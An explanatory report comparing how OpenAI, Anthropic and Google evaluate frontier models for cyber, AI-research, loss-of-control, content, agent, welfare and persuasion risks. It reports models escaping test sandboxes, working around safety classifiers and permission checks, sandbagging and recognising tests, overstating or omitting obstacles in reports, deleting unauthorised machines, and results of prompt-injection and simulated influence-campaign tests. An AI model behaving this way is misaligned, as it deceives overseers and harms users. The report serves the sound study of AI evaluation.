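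Tests led by human experts provided the more direct evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel during these tests, then built working exploits. This closely matches the threshold, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) summarizes as finding unknown vulnerabilities and exploiting them in hardened real-world systems. The Critical rating in cybersecurity rests on firmer evidence than any verdict about CB-2, because testers can watch a model break into a copy of real software. They can't have it build a biological weapon, so they must infer that ability from related tasks.

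The Critical rating affected OpenAI's own staff before it affected customers. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, limited access to them, and monitored the model's use of tools with a system that alerts people who can stop the work. It paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI still released the model, but at launch it planned to offer advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

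Anthropic reports cyber results in a separate chapter from the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It also used ExploitBench and ExploitGym, along with OSS-Fuzz and a test based on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, yet Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Two companies can therefore use some of the same benchmarks and describe the results very differently. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers, which meant blocking some harmless work.

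Google reported only that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached Google's critical capability levels for biology and cybersecurity. When the evidence is unclear in this way, the developer acts as if the model might be dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but the finding does not establish that the model has the capability. Readers can't tell from Google's finding and OpenAI's Critical rating which model is better at hacking, because the companies' levels differ and so does the strength of their claims. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* also includes separate tests of whether the safeguards cover the right cyber and weapons requests and whether they withstand attack.

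### AI that speeds up AI research

Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model also reaches the threshold if progress in AI accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI.

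This threshold includes a number that is hard to measure. Anthropic no longer relies on automated research tasks for the decision, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It did not run them for Mythos 5.1. One figure it still reports is a score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. That is above the long-run trend but roughly in line with the faster trend since Claude Mythos Preview.

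The most important evidence was Anthropic's own experience of using the model. Its researchers found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims, so they judged it far from replacing them. They are well placed to judge this, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment, and Anthropic has removed many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of its Risk Report. Anthropic also says it is less confident than before that the risk is low, because the old tests are no longer informative and it sees early signs of possible acceleration.

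Outside evaluators can do some of the checking. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own, but METR did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

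According to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated by November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The central estimate is just under a doubling, but the upper estimate is well above it. A company can defend either answer, depending on how long it thinks a speedup must last to count as "sustained" and how much of the gain it credits to AI. Even with a number in the threshold, the decision still depends heavily on judgment because the measurement is so uncertain.

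The other two developers reached different verdicts in the same season. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, but noted that AI is automating some parts of the work and that humans remain involved. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, its first externally released model with that rating. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting this "rather than dodging". OpenAI's High level is not the same as Anthropic's doubling, so the verdicts don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best AI researcher of the three models.

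### Loss of control

The usual threat model for weapons and hacking is a person misusing the AI. In loss of control, the AI itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they may not notice or be able to stop. Developers therefore have to test whether an AI tends to act this way, as well as whether it can.

Anthropic's threat model covers an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic says the threat model already applies to Mythos 5.1, so the remaining question is how likely a catastrophe is.

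Anthropic bases its conclusion that the risk is "low" on four claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The second is that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. The third is that severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behavior everywhere, is very unlikely. The fourth is that safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if some of this turns out to be wrong. Separating the claims lets critics see which one to dispute. But "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely" can't be multiplied together, so the conclusion has no probability attached.

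According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 has the best results so far on the company's automated audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitors real use inside the company, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent aim. Even that small a percentage could be many cases if the number of outputs is very large, and the monitoring may have missed others.

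OpenAI ran similar alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra, checking whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, is honest with users when a search tool is broken, and declines a tempting but forbidden shortcut in a difficult hacking problem. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations and warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed similarly on most of these tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

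Real events have probably changed the risk assessments more than test scores have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests meant to measure their hacking ability. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by such incidents.

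### Models that notice they are being tested

These tests assume that a model behaves the same way elsewhere, which has become harder to defend. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only when it detects one, which would make alignment results too favorable. It might also underperform on purpose to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging and would make a dangerous model look safe to release.

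Developers can measure only part of the problem. OpenAI looks for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how its testers will grade, reward or monitor it. This measure counts only what the model writes down, as OpenAI stressed when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card, so the true rate could be higher. OpenAI also found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This shows that Astra has the ability, but not whether it would use it unprompted.

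Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is somewhat reassuring. But monitoring would also find none if the model hid it well, and Anthropic reports weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that without a change of course, people should assume future Astra models will always know when they are in a test. He also worries about sandbagging in GPT-6.2's biology results, where scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level. A small fall has more ordinary explanations, such as random variation or more frequent refusals. OpenAI rated the models High for biology anyway, so the drop could not have loosened their safeguards. Sandbagging would matter much more on the Critical tests, where a hidden ability could change the rating.

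Developers have partial remedies for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google's weapons assessment has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic examines its models' internal workings as well as their answers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use records of ordinary work, which a model has less reason to treat as a test. Anthropic's Risk Report still lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

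### From a capability score to harm

Even an accurate score on a good test does not show how likely an attack is. For a biological attack to happen, someone must want to carry it out, get past the safeguards, ask the right questions, recognize the model's mistakes and do the physical work. The automated tests cover a small part of this process. Anthropic says that even expert researchers with long experience of language models struggle to get the most scientific help from them, which suggests that high scores overstate what a typical attacker could achieve.

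Tests can also understate the risk. A model that speeds up all biological research will speed up harmful research too, and Anthropic acknowledges that tests of specific skills may miss this. The graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the teams' work without the model rose from 8.4 working days to 15. Part of the increase may reflect such a general gain, which no single test of weapons knowledge would detect.

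Records of actual misuse would help to connect scores with harm, but few are public. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case shows that the people in these threat models are not purely hypothetical, but not whether the scientists intended to build a weapon or how much the model had helped them. The scientists also don't fit neatly into either of Anthropic's two levels. CB-1 is about people with basic technical training, and CB-2 is about teams that lack a world-leading specialist. Working scientists may have more skill than the first group and need less help from a model than the second.

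## Prohibited content, bias and agent errors, which are measured without thresholds

Developers also test for many harms that their safety frameworks don't track, including hateful language, sexual content involving children, stereotyping, false statements and the accidental deletion of a user's files. These tests produce scores, as weapons tests do, but at OpenAI and Anthropic no set score triggers obligations under the framework.

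### How a content test works

The developer collects a set of prompts for each kind of content that its policies prohibit. OpenAI draws on real conversations and picks difficult cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The new model answers every prompt. According to OpenAI's 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations, a second language model then grades each answer. OpenAI publishes the share that passed.

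OpenAI named this share *not_unsafe*. A score of 0.95 means the grader found prohibited content in 5% of the answers. The score doesn't measure whether answers were useful or true, and a model that refused every request would score 1.000, so developers also count refusals of harmless requests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests. It also renamed the measure "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words.

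These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on April 23:

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Violence (graphic content) | 0.831 | 0.846 |
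| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 |

OpenAI judged that most of the declines were not statistically significant. Some of the test sets may be small. Every extremism score in the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is consistent with a test set of 53 prompts. If the set is that size, the fall from 1.000 to 0.925 represents four bad answers.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's hate score of 0.868 and found that the failures came from requests to translate text containing prohibited content. Its policies allow such translations, so the fault was in the test. OpenAI left the score in the table and explained the problem in a note. Without that note, a reader would have concluded that GPT-5.5 had become more hateful.

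By July the hate score for the same model was 1.000, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had also merged harassment into the hate category because the two overlapped. Harassment, the lowest-scoring category for all four models in the April card, no longer had its own score on hard prompts. The merged scores for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 are identical to their old scores for hate alone, so the new category seems to contain little of the old harassment test, unless OpenAI didn't recompute the older results.

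### Hard prompts compared with ordinary traffic

OpenAI warns that these failure rates don't represent ordinary use. To estimate the rates in ordinary use, it took anonymized ChatGPT conversations that were broadly typical of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labeled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns might violate the harassment policy. The failure rate on the hard prompts was 17.8%, more than 300 times higher.

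Neither the pass rate on hard prompts nor the prevalence of violations in real use can be calculated from the other. Suppose a model passes 95% of the hard prompts in some category. Let *h* be the share of real turns that are as hard as the test prompts, and *e* the failure rate on all the others. The prevalence of violations is then 0.05*h* + *e*(1 − *h*). If the model never fails on the easier turns, it produces 500 violations per million turns when one turn in 100 is hard, but only 5 when one in 10,000 is. In the second case, a failure rate of one in 100,000 on the easier turns would add about 10 violations per million, so most violations would come from prompts that the test doesn't include.

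By July, OpenAI had improved the method and forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a billion turns would include 86,000 violations. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it advised against comparing the new rate with earlier ones, such as the 56 per 100,000.

OpenAI checked the simulation against GPT-5.5 traffic, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI left out conversations with images or other media and those of users who don't let it use their data to improve models. The automatic labels are less reliable for rare behavior. Still, these estimates are closer to a public prevalence figure than those from the simulation on internal Codex tasks.

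The two methods can give opposite results. On hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 (0.948 against 0.944), but the simulation predicted that violations in ordinary traffic would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns.

### Child safety

OpenAI tests for sexual content involving minors the same way it tests for other prohibited content. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.973 in July, up from 0.938 for GPT-5.5.

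In August OpenAI added tests of how ChatGPT treats users it classifies as under 18. The model has to follow stricter rules with them, for example by refusing romantic roleplay. OpenAI reported six scores, including one for emotional reliance. The lowest had been for eating disorders, and it rose from 0.635 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.808 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no statistically significant differences, which would be surprising if the test set were large. It later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the July version of Sol in all six areas.

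OpenAI ran the Astra tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores don't show what happens when the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged room for improvement in some areas of child safety. A month later, it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 across a group of tests that included child safety.

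### Bias, politics and elections

Anthropic's Opus 5 card, dated July 24, 2026, lists three tests under "Bias and integrity evaluations". One is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of short multiple-choice questions. A question might describe an older and a younger job applicant and ask which is bad with computers. If the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older applicant has relied on a stereotype. Other versions supply evidence, to check that the model uses it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

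The standard benchmark is in English and reflects stereotypes familiar in the United States. It covers age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race and ethnicity, religion, social class and sexual orientation, but not caste. Its format is also very different from how people use chatbots. A model can answer every question correctly and still write warmer reference letters for men than for women, or rank job applicants unfairly from their résumés.

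The second test checks for political even-handedness, or whether the model treats requests from opposing political sides with equal care. It can detect a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. The test doesn't establish which positions deserve equal treatment, and prompts about one country's disputes would reveal little about how the model handles another's.

The third covers elections. Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn conversations, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Overall, Anthropic found the two models comparable on bias and integrity.

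OpenAI's July card includes a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which measures bias toward the person using the chatbot. In earlier research on this kind of fairness, OpenAI changed the user's name, which can suggest gender or ethnicity, and compared the answers. This method can detect bias that the question-answering benchmark misses, because that benchmark tests stereotypes about people in a story. But many users never give a name, and a model could also react to dialect or spelling, which changing the name doesn't test.

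Solaiman and colleagues list unequal performance across languages as a harm, but Anthropic reports it mostly as a capability issue. It writes in the Opus 5 card that "Output quality varies by language" and gives results from three multilingual benchmarks in the capabilities chapter. A reader looking for unfair treatment of Hindi speakers, for example, would have to check that chapter as well as "bias".

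### False statements and health advice

OpenAI measures hallucinations partly with conversations in which users had reported a factual error. A grading model with web access checks the new answers, and OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are false and the share of responses with at least one false claim.

Error rates per claim and per response can improve by very different amounts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. If an older model makes 20 claims per response and 2% of them are wrong, about 33% of its responses will contain an error, assuming errors are independent. If a newer model makes 23% fewer errors per claim but 25 claims per response, about 32% of its responses will contain one. The improvement helps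 a user who checks one fact much more than a user who relies on the whole answer.

In August OpenAI added a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on those prompts and on the other two sets.

Anthropic reported that Opus 5 hallucinated slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. This is possible because models can decline to answer, so a model that attempts more questions can get more right and more wrong. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

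To test health advice, both companies use HealthBench, which awards points when an answer meets set criteria, and HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the clinicians' version, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer also loses points for leaving out something useful, so this score doesn't mean that a third of the model's advice was dangerous.

Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on the clinicians' version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2. The correction works less well for very short answers. GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 on the general version, and OpenAI linked this to its answers being about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. HealthBench doesn't measure whether the shorter answers leave patients worse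 off.

OpenAI gives health its own chapter, while Anthropic puts HealthBench under capabilities in the Opus 5 card, so the same benchmark can look like a safety test or a selling point depending on which company's card it appears in.

### Agents that follow the wrong instructions or delete the wrong files

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to test resistance to prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, got a less reassuring result with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

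Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. At OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The rest of the difference is probably because Gray Swan's attacks were harder for Astra to resist or because Astra's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios. The Gray Swan figure is more useful to a company that lets an agent read email from strangers, because an attacker can keep trying.

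Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In one OpenAI test, the model has to complete a coding task in a workspace where testers have planted changes that belong to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, down from 88% for GPT-5.5. It both finished the task correctly and left the user's work alone only 44% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them.

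In one agent error from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them in one location, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

For Astra, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, sales software and project management tools. It gave the model ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but always left a safe way to finish. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The table shows how often things went wrong in these deliberately tricky situations:

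| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

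Most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself. The policy helped Sol a great deal but did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a model that doesn't detect a leak would not ask about it.

### The model's own welfare

Anthropic also assesses possible harm to the model itself, which few developers report on. If an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally, its developer could wrong it by training or using it in certain ways. Whether any current model has them is an open question.

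In automated interviews, Opus 5 rated its feelings about its circumstances, and its ratings were among the most positive and consistent of any model Anthropic had evaluated. The company also studied which tasks the model preferred, what trade-offs it would make over changes intended to benefit it, and its apparent mood during training and use, which was neutral to mildly positive. Opus 5 estimated a higher probability than earlier models did that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally.

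The interviews are weak evidence because Anthropic trains the model in how to talk, and that training may produce a contented tone. The most frequent concern in Opus 5's responses was that its self-reports might be unreliable. Task choices are a useful second source, but the same training shapes them. Anthropic's conclusion that the model's welfare is "broadly similar" to that of earlier models is about as much as these methods can support. A threshold would make little sense because nobody knows what score would indicate suffering.

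### Releasing a model that scored worse

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6. Its tests had found three statistically significant declines in the new Sol compared with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 |

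The failure rate on the self-harm test had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and the rate for sexual content had nearly tripled. OpenAI published the figures and released the model the same day. It said that a separate safeguard is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and that under-18s have further protection from sexual content and gore. It also reported no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments with the model. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

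These are reasonable arguments, especially the one about online experiments, which are closer to real use than prompts chosen for their difficulty. But OpenAI gave no figures for the experiments, and an experiment can easily miss a rise in something rare. Without a threshold, OpenAI could decide for itself that its explanation was good enough, rather than having to show before release that the safeguards were adequate.

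In OpenAI's November 2025 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking also scored lower than its predecessor, falling from 0.815 to 0.747 on harassment and from 0.953 to 0.901 on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI called the lower scores for harassment, hate and sexual content "light regressions" and said it was working on them. In the April 2026 card, GPT-5.2 outscored GPT-5.1 in all of these categories. A developer may fix such a problem without a threshold, but users have the weaker model until it does.

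Anthropic made a similar decision in June, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and would address it in training for later models. The new prompt doesn't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's app, because that company writes its own instructions.

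Fixed thresholds would be hard to set for these tests. OpenAI builds its prompts around the failures of existing models and changes the prompts, policies and graders over time, so a pass mark of 0.95 could unintentionally become stricter or looser. A limit on estimated violations in real traffic would be more stable, though OpenAI has also changed how it estimates them. OpenAI has already moved toward binding tests for agents. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from wider use by OpenAI staff.

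## Persuasion and manipulation, which developers classify differently

Chatbots can change people's minds, and someone could use that ability to sway an election, recruit for a terrorist group or run a fraud. Developers classify this harm differently, and the classification determines whether they test for it against a threshold. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own list of severe risks. Anthropic also has thresholds for manipulation, but they are in a separate document written to comply with the law.

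### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each from Low to Critical. A model would be rated Critical for persuasion if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

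Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has three tracked categories, and persuasion isn't one of them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI left persuasion to its usage policies instead. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or as part of its existing rules on developing and using models.

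Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He points to the old Critical threshold, which does weaken OpenAI's case. An AI that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest could presumably talk an engineer into sabotaging a power plant, which would be severe by most definitions. OpenAI could argue more convincingly that no model is close to that level, but that would be a reason to keep measuring and report a low rating, as developers have done for other risks.

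OpenAI still used the same three categories in November 2026, in the Preparedness Assessment of its GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI could report a persuasion test elsewhere in a card, but the result would not lead to a High or Critical rating.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, announced on September 22. The threshold covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and kept manipulation as one of three misuse risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

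Developers disagree partly about what the category includes. "Persuasion" is broad enough to cover an honest argument for wearing a seat belt. Google's definition requires misuse, a large effect and high stakes, which makes the category easier to defend as a severe risk. However, in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called research on severe manipulation "nascent" and both the threshold and its own assessment "exploratory".

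### Google's experiments with people

Google tests manipulation on human participants. When it introduced the threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described the design of these evaluations in March.

The researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes, and assign each person at random to one of three groups. One group has no contact with an AI, one talks to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, and one talks to a model without those instructions. Afterward the researchers measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them, because people may say they have changed their minds without doing anything differently. The session ends with a survey and a debriefing.

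The researchers measure the model's propensity to use manipulative tactics and its efficacy, meaning how much it changes beliefs and behavior compared with the group that had no AI. Comparing the two AI groups also helps separate what a model does by default from what a malicious user could make it do.

Google's framework concentrates on "outcome harms", such as financial loss, psychological damage or weakened democracy, which it distinguishes from the harm of the manipulative process itself. A chatbot that used false urgency to get someone to book a useful medical checkup would arguably wrong that person, but wouldn't cause the kind of outcome the threshold covers. Google also limited the Gemini 3 Pro assessment to domains where its experts thought severe harm was most likely. This is a sensible use of a limited number of participants, though a model could be more manipulative on a subject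 the experts didn't choose.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has 15 pages on manipulation, about 11 of which assess the model against the threshold. But the headings for its safeguard tests mention only cybersecurity and weapons.

### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a covert operation on social media, which is a different ability from winning an argument. A model that argues no better than a human could still be dangerous if it could manage hundreds of fake accounts for weeks.

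The thresholds are in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The code lists harmful manipulation as a risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also have interpersonal skills, including building relationships, exploiting trust and changing a person's beliefs over the long term without the person noticing.

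In the test, the model gets tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated platforms. Anthropic made the simulation harder in July 2026 for the Claude Opus 5 card. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and it can read replies to its posts. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often accounts can post. The person in charge of the campaign may change its objective partway through.

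Anthropic tests its models in two scenarios. In the first, the model tries to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate by posing as ordinary citizens. In the second, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and writes emotional messages to deepen them. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of fake personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. It uses helpful-only versions of its models because the released versions refuse the task.

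| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 "well below" the capability needed for an autonomous operation and said the model would need substantial human direction. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with Tier 2. The two models' scores differ by only 2.5 points on polarization, though by 6 on voter suppression. Either a few points near the top of the scale represent a large gain in ability, or Anthropic was too confident when it wrote "well below."

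Anthropic classified Tier 2 as "inconclusive" for Mythos 5.1 and gave two reasons. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer distinguished between models around the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, but part of the Tier 2 definition depends on how real people respond, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether a new belief lasts.

The second reason is sound, but it applies to any score on this test. Even a high score could not have shown that a model had reached Tier 2, although a low one could have shown that it was below that tier. Anthropic says it is improving its safeguards while it develops a more realistic evaluation. Google's method measures changes in real people, so it would supply some of the missing evidence.

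Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 at running influence campaigns and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, so it is probably in or near the Tier 2 range. The released model had also become less resistant to requests for help with influence operations in longer conversations.

Those conversations come from a test that Anthropic introduced for Mythos 5.1, with 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios. A simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, often while asking for ordinary work such as debugging code or editing text. Partial help counts as a failure. In one case, Mythos 5.1 helped write legitimate messages for a campaign but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule or fake account histories, which would have made the accounts look independent.

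The multi-turn election test that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5 has 120 conversations, on subjects such as targeting voters by personality and cloning officials' voices. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 91% of them and Mythos 5.1 throughout 90%, a difference well within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 repeatedly refused to make a list of fabricated supporters for one user, but it explained how to make one while refusing.

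### A threshold does not make a model refuse

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would agree to persuade people of harmful things, on topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. The latest GPT and Claude models they tested almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak.

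OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework by then, while Google had a threshold for manipulation, yet Google's model was not the more cautious of the two. The results are compatible with Google's framework, because the threshold is about how much a model can change beliefs, and this test measured only whether it would try. The results predate Gemini 4, so Google may have improved since.

Refusals also depend heavily on the topic. In August 2025 tests, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Complying can be reasonable. A student preparing for a debate, for example, has a good reason to ask for a one-sided case on gun control, and a developer that blocked such requests would make its model less useful without preventing much harm.

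### How much people change their minds

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and found that conversations with AI can shift political opinions. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions did so by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a smaller effect. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

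If extra training can increase a model's persuasive effect by half, a developer that tests only the finished product before release may underestimate what a well-funded campaign could do with a model it can retrain.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects of around 10 points.

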